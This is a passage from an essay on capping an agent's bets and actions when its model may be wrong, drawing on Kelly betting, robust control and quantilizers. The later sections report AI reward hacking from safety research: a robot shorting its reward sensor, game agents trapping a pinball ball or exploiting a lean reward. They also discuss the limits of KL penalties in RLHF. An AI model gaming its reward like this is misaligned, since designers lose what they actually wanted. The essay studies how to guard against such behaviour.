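| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.86 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 1.13 | 6.87 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 0.41 | 19.59 |

For estimates of 1 or 2 percent, all five answers are fairly close. For an estimate of 20 percent, the right stake could be anything from 0.4 to nearly 20 percent of wealth, even though most of the estimates and errors the bettor has seen would look much the same in each case.

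### Still heavier tails call for a smaller stake

With Cauchy errors, the posterior mean peaks at about 1.5 percent for estimates near 5 percent, then falls towards zero as the estimates grow more extreme.

For example, an estimate of 20 percent could come from a true edge of 4 percent or from one of zero. With double-exponential errors, the estimate is 17 times as likely if the edge is 4 percent, and this ratio is the same for any estimate above 4 percent. With Cauchy errors the ratio is only 1.55, and it is below 1.1 for an estimate of 100 percent. An error of 96 points is then only slightly more likely than one of 100, so the estimate gives almost no information about the edge.

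Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out conditions under which the posterior ignores an extreme observation in this way. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, by O'Hagan and Pericchi, reviews the proofs that followed. When the prior and the data conflict, the posterior discounts the source with the heavier tail. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the results fall far short of covering models as complex as those used in practice. The theory now covers some regression models, including those in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025).

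The agent rejects outliers only partly if it also has to learn how large its errors usually are. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that when errors follow a Student-t distribution, a family that includes the Cauchy, each outlier still raises the estimated scale of all the errors. One wildly wrong estimate can therefore make the agent trust its sound estimates too little.

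When errors are this heavy-tailed, a cap only approximates the best rule, but it loses much less than scaling by a fraction. At an estimate of 20 percent with Cauchy errors, a capped stake of 3 percent loses about 0.03 percent of wealth per bet, while a scaled stake of 10 percent loses about 0.46 percent. The bettor would do even better to stake almost nothing and look for a fault in her model.

### Heavy-tailed edges reverse the answer

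If true edges are heavy-tailed and errors are normal, large estimates are mostly right. Each entry in the last column of the table is the estimate x minus the entry in the Cauchy-error column, because the edges and errors have swapped distributions. At an estimate of 20 percent, the posterior mean is 19.6 percent. A 3 percent cap would capture only about 28 percent of the available growth, compared with 76 percent for half Kelly.

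Internet companies face this case when they run A/B tests, which show a new feature to randomly chosen users and measure its effect. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes evidence from Bing, Facebook and eBay that most ideas have almost no effect and a few have large effects. The measurement errors are close to normal because the companies assign users at random and use large samples. A typical Bing experiment has 20 million users and a standard error of 0.0224 percent.

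Azevedo and colleagues calculate how large an estimated gain must be for an idea to be worth its cost. If adopting the idea costs the equivalent of a 0.01 percent gain, the estimate must be at least 2.39 standard errors above zero. If the cost is five times as high, the threshold rises only to 3.61. At the lower threshold the estimate is 0.054 percent, of which 19 percent remains after correction. At the higher one it is 0.081 percent, of which 62 percent remains. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing effects would keep about 40 percent of both estimates, overvaluing the smaller and undervaluing the larger.

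*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) gets a similar response from a mixture of normal distributions. Suppose 95 percent of ideas come from a group with tiny effects, whose variance is one tenth of the error variance, and 5 percent come from a group whose variance is 25 times the error variance. An estimate two standard errors from zero probably belongs to the first group, and the formula keeps 14 percent of it. An estimate five standard errors from zero almost certainly belongs to the second, and the formula keeps 96 percent. When the data can be trusted, *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends heavy-tailed priors for the same reason, since they let strong data override a mistaken prior.

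### A cap without a model of the tail

These calculations all assume a particular distribution of errors. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering*, derives a cap from a weaker assumption. The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings. It corrects its last estimate in proportion to the gap between each new reading and the prediction, so a single bad reading can move the estimate any distance.

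Ruckdeschel assumes that a share r of readings is junk, unrelated to the truth and with any distribution, and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case mean squared error. That rule computes the posterior mean as if there were no junk, then clips it at a fixed distance from the prior mean. Lost growth in betting is also a squared error, so it follows by a short original argument that scaling and then capping minimizes the worst-case loss of growth when a share r of the estimates is junk.

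In the standard normal case, the best cap is the one at which (1 − r) times the average amount by which honest corrected estimates exceed the cap equals r times the cap. With both standard deviations at 2 points, the bettor halves each estimate and caps the result at 2.8 percent if r, the share of junk estimates, is 1 percent, at 2.0 percent if it is 5 percent, and at 1.2 percent if it is 20 percent. A twentyfold difference in r changes the cap by a factor of only about 2.3, so a rough guess at r is good enough.

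Ruckdeschel compares the loss from clipping to an insurance premium. If no estimate is junk, the 2 percent cap gives up about 6 percent of the attainable growth. If 5 percent of the estimates are junk and every junk estimate comes out at 40 percent, halving alone stakes 20 percent on worthless bets, and growth averages about −0.09 percent per bet. Adding the cap raises the average to about +0.008 percent. The bettor should not choose the premium by habit, however. *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) notes that in some problems ignoring a new reading altogether might lose only 5 percent, so no amount of clipping could lose 10 percent.

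The relevant r is the share of junk among the bets the agent actually makes. If an agent searches a thousand options, 1 percent of them junk with wild estimates, and takes the ten with the highest estimates, all ten may be junk. Because the best cap falls to zero as r approaches 1, a designer who calculates r from all the options will then set the cap much too high.

### "Just fix the prior"

An agent that knew how its edges and errors were distributed would not need a cap. It could compute the posterior mean of its edge, which would level off or fall wherever it should, so adding a cap would either change nothing or make the result worse. On this view, a designer who wants a cap should correct the agent's beliefs instead.

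The logic is sound, but the agent rarely has the data to apply it. The right response to an estimate of 20 percent depends on how often errors of about that size occur, and most agents have seen few or none. Suppose the edges and ordinary errors are normal, with standard deviations of 2 points, but 1 estimate in 1,000 is junk that could fall anywhere between −40 and 40 percent. There is a 61 percent chance that 500 past forecasts contain no junk, so the agent may well leave it out of its model. At an estimate of 8 percent, the right stake is about 4 percent with or without junk in the model. At 20 percent, the estimate is almost certainly junk, and the right stake is close to zero instead of the 10 percent that a model without junk would give. Even if only one estimate in a billion were junk, an estimate of 20 percent would have an 86 percent chance of being junk. The agent could not tell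 from any realistic record of past forecasts whether the rate is one in a billion or zero.

People also tend to understate the tails of their errors. Bailey (2016) checked how well 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields agreed, given their stated uncertainties. A normal distribution produces disagreements of five standard errors or more about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found them up to 100,000 times as often, and the differences often followed a distribution close to the Cauchy. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, found overconfidence in physical measurements, population forecasts and US energy forecasts, and described the large errors with exponential tails. Neither study covers betting edges, but both examined estimates by experts who were trying to state their errors honestly.

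Errors can have exponential tails even if each one is drawn from a normal distribution. If the variance differs from one estimate to the next and follows an exponential distribution, the errors as a whole are exactly double-exponential. An agent that knows its average accuracy can therefore still need something like a cap, because it cannot tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

Past data can also fail because the future differs from the past. Li proves that researchers cannot determine from any amount of historical data how much more often a bad market regime will recur, and treats this figure as an assumption they must state.

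But not all of these arguments lead to a cap imposed from outside, because a designer could instead build heavy-tailed errors into the agent's model and let the agent calculate its own stake. If the errors really resemble a Cauchy distribution, this works better than a cap, because the agent reduces its stake when its estimates are most extreme. An outside limit adds protection if the agent can revise its own error model, or if the fault that inflates the estimate also corrupts the agent's correction for it.

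The designer also has little data on the tail of the true edges. If edges and errors are independent and have the same distribution, whatever its shape, symmetry makes the posterior mean of the edge exactly half of the estimate x. Heavy-tailed errors therefore justify a cap only if their tails are heavier than those of the edges, and the designer cannot tell from one surprising estimate whether they are. Ruckdeschel describes the same difficulty in tracking. A strange reading could mean that the object jumped or that the instrument failed, and only later readings can distinguish the two.

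Knowing where the estimates come from can help in choosing between scaling and capping. In an A/B test, random assignment and a large sample keep the errors close to normal, apart from faults such as a broken counter, so a tight cap would mostly discard real discoveries. In a betting market, competition tends to remove large edges, but nothing comparable limits the errors in a bettor's model, so an estimated edge of 20 percent is more likely to come from a faulty model than from a good bet.

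## Robust control and planning for the worst nearby model

The right stake depends heavily on how a model's errors are distributed, which few agents know. Robust methods try to avoid needing that distribution. The designer specifies a set of models that might be true, called the ambiguity set, without assigning them probabilities. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the set, which is known as max-min choice.

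Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates the rule with an old puzzle. A hiker walks one mile into a dense forest from a straight road, takes a nap and wakes with no idea which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then follow a circle around his starting point until he met the road, which would take at most 7.28 miles. The path with the lowest maximum distance takes at most about 6.40 miles. He can find that path without any probabilities, but he needs to know where the road could be, which he can work out here because he knows it is straight and one mile away.

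In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave max-min choice its modern foundation by proving that an agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if it maximized the lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, meaning that an agent indifferent between two uncertain options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximization.

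### An opponent who pays to distort the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a version of this idea from control engineering, for an agent that has one main model q and does not fully trust it. They imagine an opponent who replaces q with a less favourable model p and pays for the difference. The price depends on relative entropy, written R(p‖q), which is the average of ln(p/q) when p is true. It is also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the models agree and grows as p gives more weight to outcomes that are rare under q. If the opponent pays θ per unit, an action with utility u is worth

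min over p of { E_p[u] + θ·R(p‖q) }.

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/θ) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this choice of p back into the expression gives

−θ ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

The agent can therefore calculate the value from q alone, without searching through alternative models. A high θ penalizes departures from q heavily, so the agent trusts q almost completely. As θ falls to zero, the agent considers only the worst outcome that q allows.

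In the constraint version, the opponent faces no penalty but must keep R(p‖q) below a limit η. This is max-min choice over a fixed set of models. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues worked out the link in detail in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004). Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) point out that the set stays the same whatever the agent plans to do. An opponent penalized for each unit of R(p‖q), by contrast, chooses a larger R(p‖q) when the agent has more at stake. For a single decision, one can usually find a θ that leads to the same choice as a given η. But the same pair will generally lead to different choices on the next decision, so the two versions are different rules for sizing a stake.

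### The ambiguity set determines the rule

The example is again a bettor who values wealth by its logarithm and can bet at even money on a coin that lands heads with probability p under her model. Her Kelly stake is 2p − 1, which is also her estimated edge.

With an entropy penalty, the best stake f satisfies

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(θ/(1+θ)).

For small edges, this is about θ/(1 + θ) times the Kelly stake, so θ = 1 gives half Kelly. The bettor stakes the same as someone who trusts the model fully but is more averse to risk. Maenhout (2004), in *Robust portfolio rules and asset pricing*, similarly found that worry about the model sharply lowers an investor's demand for shares. For large edges, the formula is less cautious than half Kelly because it halves the logarithm of the odds rather than the stake. A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75 percent.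 The bettor then stakes 50 percent of her wealth, compared with 40 percent under half Kelly.

Suppose instead that the true edge can lie anywhere within d of the estimate x. The worst case is x − d, so she stakes x − d, or nothing if that is negative. A hard cap of d would stake min(x, d), so the interval rule stakes exactly what the cap would cut off. It stakes nothing on edges smaller than d and reduces the stakes on large ones by only a small fraction. An entropy limit has much the same effect. If returns are normal with standard deviation σ, lowering their average by d requires a relative entropy of d²/(2σ²), so a limit of η lets the opponent lower the average by σ√(2η) whatever the estimate is.

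A designer might also suppose that the model is void with probability ε, and that the worst then happens, which on a coin is a certain loss. The chance of winning falls to (1 − ε)p, and the stake to 2(1 − ε)p − 1. The stake cannot exceed 1 − 2ε, even if the model gives heads a probability of 1. The robust rule therefore sets a limit that holds whatever the model predicts, but the limit is loose. If ε is 5 percent, the limit is 90 percent of wealth. A limit of 5 percent would need an ε of 47.5 percent, and the bettor would then refuse every coin to which her model gives less than about a 95 percent chance of heads. A hard cap of 5 percent would let her bet on all the favourable coins.

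The same assumption is more useful when a bet can lose more than the stake. If the worst outcome is a loss of M times the stake, the limit becomes (1 − ε)/M − ε. With M = 100, this is the Kelly stake that Hsieh and colleagues derived for a bet with a rare large loss. The designer sets M and ε beforehand, so the limit no longer depends on that loss appearing in the bettor's data.

Another ambiguity set lets the opponent multiply the model's probability for any outcome by up to 1/α. The opponent does this to the worst outcomes, so an action's value is its average result over the worst fraction α of cases. When losses are measured in money, this average is called conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. Unlike ordinary value-at-risk, it reflects the size of the extreme losses. If α is one half, the opponent can double the probability of tails, so a coin with a 90 percent chance of heads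 is treated as having an 80 percent chance, and the log-wealth bettor stakes 60 percent of wealth.

The table shows the stakes for the five robust rules as a percentage of wealth. The interval extends 10 points on either side of the estimated edge.

| Model's probability | Full Kelly | Entropy penalty, θ = 1 | Entropy limit, η = 0.005 | Fixed interval | Model void, ε = 5% | Probabilities up to doubled |
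|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 75% | 50 | 27 | 41 | 40 | 42.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 80 | 50 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 60 |
| 99% | 98 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

If the true probability is 55 percent, any stake above about 20 percent of wealth loses money in the long run. Under all five rules, the bettor stakes at least half of their wealth when the model's probability is 90 percent, and at least four fifths when it is 99 percent. The rules restrict stakes more when the model's probability is modest than when it is extreme. With a 10 percent cap, the bettor would stake 10 percent in every row.

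In multi-period problems, the result also depends on which errors the opponent can introduce. *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (Balter, Maenhout and Xing, 2023) studies investors whose model treats each period's return as independent of the last. Most of them fear that returns will persist or reverse, which would spoil their plans to hedge or speculate over time. An investor with logarithmic utility makes no such plans, so this kind of misspecification does not change her stake.

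### A confident error moves the whole set

These rules do little to limit extreme estimates because they start from the model's own estimate. When a mistaken model's estimate rises, the worst nearby model's estimate rises too.

With relative entropy, the set can also shrink as the model becomes more confident. A limit of 0.005 lets the opponent lower a probability of 55 percent to 50, but 90 percent only to about 87, and 99 percent only to about 98. Relative entropy reflects how quickly data would reveal a difference between two models. If heads had a probability of 99 percent, a few extra tails would soon stand out, so even a small change in the probability uses up much of the limit. An overconfident model therefore gets less protection from the same η.

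Robust control based on relative entropy gives no protection against outcomes to which the agent's model assigns zero probability. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2025, trace this to one of their axioms. If the agent has a single model, and that model is certain that two actions will have the same result, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Any alternative model that gives weight to an outcome the first one rules out therefore carries an infinite penalty. A bettor whose model leaves out the possibility that a bookmaker refuses to pay will still ignore it after the robust correction. The axiom is optional, and without it the theory allows measures of distance that keep such penalties finite, but relative entropy still makes them infinite.

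One reply is to base the size of the set on data. Barlevy describes the usual approach, which is to include only models that would be hard to reject in favour of the main one using historical data. For a coin near 50 percent, an η of 0.005 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval from about 380 tosses. This makes the choice of η less arbitrary and protects against sampling error, but it does little to protect against a model with the wrong structure. With a hundred times as many tosses, the interval narrows from 5 points either side to half a point, even if the next toss will use a different coin.

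### Adding a model that the agent cannot change

A better reply is to include models that differ in structure. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues start from a set Q of "structured" models, each with a scientific or practical rationale, such as several competing climate models. The agent fears that all of them are wrong, so it also considers "unstructured" models, which have no rationale of their own and cost more the further they lie from the nearest member of Q. The paper calls these a "protective belt" around the structured models. With relative entropy as the distance, an action is worth

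min over q in Q of { −θ ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)] }.

The agent applies Hansen and Sargent's formula to each structured model and takes the lowest value. As θ grows without limit, this becomes a max-min choice over the structured models alone. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent misspecification neutral, because it worries about which structured model is right but not that all of them may be wrong.

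On the coin, a second model can turn this criterion into a hard cap. Suppose Q contains the agent's own model and a fixed model that gives heads a probability of 55 percent. For any bet on heads, the less favourable model is the one with the lower probability. Without the belt, the agent therefore stakes the smaller of two Kelly stakes,

min(x, 10%).

This is a 10 percent cap. With the belt and θ = 1, the agent stakes about half of that, so the rule both scales and caps the stake. The stake is the same whether the agent's own model gives a probability of 90 or 99 percent.

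The equivalence depends on who controls Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues treat the set as given. If the agent can drop the second model after deciding that the evidence is against it, the cap disappears too. The designer must also choose a second model that is neither too optimistic nor so pessimistic that it rules out every bet. This requires the same rough knowledge of the smallest likely edge as choosing L directly. Choosing L is simpler for a single coin, but a second model is more useful when bets differ in their odds and possible losses, because it can imply a different limit for each.

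The worst-case rule is essential here. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also develop a Bayesian version, in which the agent averages over the structured models using prior weights. If the agent gives both models equal weight and doesn't fear misspecification, it puts the probability of heads at 72.5 percent when its own model gives 90, and it stakes 45 percent of its wealth. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate doubts about these weights from doubts about the models themselves, so a designer can guard against either or both. More doubt about the weights brings the average closer to the worst case.

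Sometimes the evidence supports a set of models with no central one. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, uses the range of estimates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for the cost of cutting one more tonne of carbon. Because the panel warned that these estimates are not random draws from a distribution, Hill takes only an upper and a lower bound at each level of emissions and considers every cost curve that fits between them. Other problems require considering both several structured models and the models close to them, as Hansen and Sargent (2022) do in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*.

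The economist Lars Svensson objects that highly unlikely models, at the edge of the set, can determine the decision. In the coin example, a model that the designer considers almost certainly wrong could hold every stake at 10 percent. Christopher Sims argues that a policymaker should instead assign subjective probabilities, since max-min choice can violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one action whichever way an event turned out, you should prefer it before you know the outcome. Barlevy replies that judging the worst case unlikely requires the probabilities whose absence led to the method, and that the choice of criterion is ultimately a matter of taste.

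Barlevy's reply is convincing only where the designer has no idea of the probabilities. Most designers have some idea, and Sims suggests using it by working out what beliefs would justify the robust action and asking whether they are reasonable. For the 90 percent coin with θ = 1, the bettor acts as if the probability were 75 percent. A designer who suspects the true figure may be 55 percent can see that the penalty is too weak.

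The statistician Leonard Savage thought max-min choice was too pessimistic and proposed minimizing the largest regret, the gap between the result and the best one attainable. On the approximate growth curve, regret depends on the squared distance from the right stake. If the true edge can lie equally far above or below the estimate, minimizing the largest regret leads to the full Kelly stake, so the bettor's uncertainty about her estimate does not reduce her bet.

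### Whether doubt calls for a weaker response

Doubt about a model does not always call for a smaller action, though every robust rule so far that changes the bettor's stake reduces it. Since William Brainard's 1967 paper on monetary policy, economists have debated how such doubt should affect the size of an action.

In Brainard's model, a policymaker sees that a variable such as inflation will miss its target by x. An action of size r reduces the miss by k·r on average, but the multiplier k is uncertain, with variance σ². The expected squared miss, leaving out a constant, is

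(x − kr)² + σ²r².

The best action is (x/k) · k²/(k² + σ²), which is the full correction, x/k, multiplied by a shrinkage factor. Suppose inflation is 2 points too high (x = 2), k is 1 and σ is 0.5. A full correction of 2 has an expected squared miss of 1.0. A correction of 1.6 leaves inflation 0.4 points too high on average but lowers the expected squared miss to 0.8, because a smaller action adds less random variation.

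Brainard assumed that the policymaker knows the mean and variance of the multiplier. Barlevy solves the problem for a policymaker who knows only its range. If the range is 0.5 to 2, the robust correction is again 1.6, which balances the harm from a weak effect against the harm from a strong one. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5, the robust policymaker makes the full correction of 2, just as she would if she were certain that the multiplier was 1. If the effect might be even slightly negative, she does nothing. When the lower end of the range is near zero, a small change in it can therefore switch her from the full correction to none. With a range of 0.01 to 1.99, she makes the full correction because its worst-case squared miss is 3.92, compared with 4 for inaction.

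Early applications of robust control to monetary policy mostly found the opposite of Brainard's result. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, lists papers by Sargent, by Marc Giannoni, and by Alexei Onatski and James Stock in which robust policymakers react more strongly to news than confident ones. Ulf Söderström also found that uncertainty can call for a stronger response, but his policymaker knows the probabilities, so worst-case reasoning does not explain his result.

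Barlevy's simplified version of Sargent's argument shows why. A share ρ of each period's disturbance carries over into the next, and new shocks arrive all the time. The policymaker offsets a fixed share a of last period's disturbance. If she knows that ρ is 0.7, she sets a to 0.7. If ρ could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the extra loss from a wrong response is proportional to

(ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²).

With a at 0.7, the loss is 0.05 if ρ is 0.5 but 0.21 if ρ is 0.9. The policymaker's error is the same size in both cases, but it does more damage when ρ is 0.9 because more persistent disturbances build up. The robust choice sets a to about 0.77, which makes the two losses equal and lowers the worst case to 0.09. A Bayesian who thought 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely would respond even more strongly, with a at about 0.82. A research note from the Federal Reserve (2018) likewise treats uncertainty about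 the persistence of inflation as an exception to Brainard's rule.

In Brainard's case, the policymaker is unsure about the strength of her own action, so she can remove the added risk by doing nothing. In Sargent's, she is unsure about the disturbance, and doing nothing leaves her fully exposed, with an extra loss of about 4.3 if ρ is 0.9. A bettor is in Brainard's position, because an error in her model costs her nothing if she does not bet, so a cap on her stake limits the damage. A cap on how far a central bank may change interest rates would limit the damage from an unexpectedly powerful policy but increase the damage from unexpectedly persistent inflation.

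"Stronger" can be ambiguous when the policymaker has more than one target. In Barlevy's simplified version of Giannoni's model, a shock raises inflation by 1 point, and the policymaker can lower it only by reducing output. She minimizes the sum of the squared misses on both targets. If each point of output lowers inflation by 1 point, she does best to accept a miss of 0.5 on each. If the effect could be as small as 0.5, she plans for that case and lets inflation stay 0.8 points too high, protecting output more firmly and fighting inflation less. This lowers the worst-case loss from 1.25 to 0.80, but raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.68 if the effect is actually 1.

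Estimated models of the US economy give mixed results on whether robust policy responds more strongly. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found stronger responses in most cases but not all, and the policies depended heavily on how they described the uncertainty. In a model where people look ahead, *Monetary Policy Attenuation as Robust Response to Misspecified Dynamics* found that robust rules were less aggressive. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's principle as good advice in general, but argue that it makes a central bank too cautious because it takes private expectations as given.

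Even investors, who can usually reduce their risk by holding cash, do not always invest less when they doubt their model. *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* (Xepapadeas and Vardas, 2004) derives a robust portfolio rule under which an investor can hold more risky assets in total than one who trusts the model. With two risky assets, she holds more of one and less of the other. A cap on total risky holdings could block that shift, whereas a separate cap on the asset she distrusts would not.

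## Quantilizers as a cap on departure from ordinary behaviour

A limit on money helps when an action needs money to do harm, but many harmful actions cost almost nothing. For example, a cap on a trading program's stakes would not stop it from spreading a false rumour about a company. A designer can instead limit how far the program's choices depart from those of people doing the same work.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, the designer supplies a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a person would take it. A quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top actions whose base probabilities add up to q, and picks among them at random in proportion to those probabilities. At q = 1, it imitates the base distribution.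 As q approaches zero, its choice narrows to the action with the highest estimated utility among those with a nonzero base probability.

Suppose the base distribution comes from records of human traders, and the agent's estimates leave out fines and lawsuits. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Action | Base probability | Estimated profit | Hidden cost | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
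| Hold cash | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 35% | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Buy well-researched shares | 20% | 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
| Buy shares with borrowed money | 4.8% | 0.5 | 0 | 48% |
| Spread a false rumour | 0.2% | 2 | 10 | 2% |

The top tenth of the base distribution contains the rumour (0.2 percent), the purchases with borrowed money (4.8 percent) and a quarter of the purchases of researched shares (5 percent). Dividing each percentage by 0.1 gives the last column. After hidden costs, the human traders earn $103,000 on average and the quantilizer earns $230,000. An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would spread the rumour every time and lose $8 million.

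### The bound on hidden costs

A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the top share by q. Actions outside the top share get a probability of zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. For every action a, the quantilizer's probability P(a) therefore satisfies

P(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost, zero or positive, that the estimates leave out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

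average cost under P ≤ (1/q) × average cost under D.

In the example, the traders' average hidden cost is 0.2 percent of 10, or 0.02. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average hidden cost cannot exceed 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. Here it is exactly 0.2 because the only costly action is in the top tenth. With q = 0.01, the limit would be 2. The designer needs to know only the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, not which actions are costly.

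Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same protection has a higher estimated utility. Suppose the designer requires the average cost to stay within 1/q times the base's average, whatever the costs turn out to be. A strategy that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break this requirement if that action were the only costly one, so no action's probability can exceed D(a)/q. The best strategy within these limits gives the highest-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

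The ceiling is a hard cap on probability ratios instead of money. If the agent's model raised the rumour's estimated profit from $2 million to $2 billion, the chance of the rumour would stay at 2 percent, because the estimates affect only the ranking. (Conditional value at risk imposes the same ratio limit on an imagined opponent.) However, the cap limits only how often harm occurs. When the quantilizer does spread the rumour, it still causes the full $10 million loss. A cap on the possible loss would limit the size of the harm instead, so a designer may want both.

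### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

Many AI agents learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

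In the simplest version of their model, the agent can stay in any state it likes, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Let s be the share of states with a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common enough for at least a share 1 − δ of all states to pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most s/(1 − δ), and any other state that passes gives a true reward of at least δ. With the best threshold, δ = 1 − √s, the agent's average reward is at least

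(1 − √s)².

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose almost everything, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption.

Choosing at random does not help if the agent randomizes over the wrong things. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states picks the good one half the time. Everitt and colleagues warn that, with long plans, sampling among the highest-scoring ones gives no protection if many plans collect their reward from the same corrupt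 state. Their general quantilizer therefore samples plans that draw reward from different states, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy, which they consider impractical.

### Hidden gains weaken the guarantee

The proof assumes that the estimates leave out only costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens if they also leave out benefits. He writes true performance as the explicit reward that the agent can see plus an implicit reward that it cannot. He assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k across human demonstrations of the task. If it can never exceed c, a quantilizer's average performance is at least

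average explicit reward − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

In the trading example, k is 0.02 and c is zero, so the hidden loss is at most 0.2. If actions could also have hidden benefits of up to 0.1, the maximum loss would rise to 1.1. In the traders' average, small hidden benefits from common actions could offset much larger costs from rare ones. A quantilizer that drops the common actions loses those benefits and takes on more of the costs.

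If hidden effects can help without limit but hurt only up to some amount, either pure optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee. For example, if no hidden cost could exceed $0.5 million, always choosing the action with the highest estimate would guarantee at least $1.5 million. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Carey also shows that a common compromise, maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations, can lose without limit. When actions vary continuously, such an agent chooses one action whose base probability is zero, and nothing in the demonstrations limits the harm from that action.

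*When to use quantilization* discusses which of these cases resembles real tasks. An agent acting freely in the world may cause very large gains or losses through long chains of effects, so only imitation is safe in theory. Quantilization could suit a narrower task if doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and if people convey everything important through either the reward or their own behaviour. The essay argues that a teacher may forget to mention some mistakes, but should not forget the ones she often makes herself.

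### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, each with a flawed explicit reward. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward.

| Game | Demonstrations | What the agent was rewarded for | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying upright and moving forward |
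| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's score | A high score without trapping the ball |

Agents trained only to maximize the explicit reward exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. Quantilizers did better than these agents in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse in the other two games.

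The theory guarantees something only in pinball, because that is the only one of the three games where the implicit reward is only ever a penalty. The guarantee sets a minimum level of performance but does not imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation. It also applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents had to learn from samples. A smaller q leaves them fewer games to learn from, and the top tenth of the pinball games is only 38 games. In pinball, reducing q did not even clearly raise the explicit reward.

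### The KL penalty and extreme estimates

Developers of language models usually discourage departures from ordinary behaviour with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out the solution, in which the probability of each answer a with predicted reward U(a) is proportional to

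D(a) · exp(U(a)/β).

With a KL penalty, the agent makes highly rated answers more likely, using a formula similar to the one Hansen and Sargent's imaginary opponent uses to make bad outcomes more likely. The penalty is a form of tuned optimization. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the original model, but no value of β sets a fixed ceiling on the ratio of new to old probabilities, because the ratio grows exponentially with the estimate.

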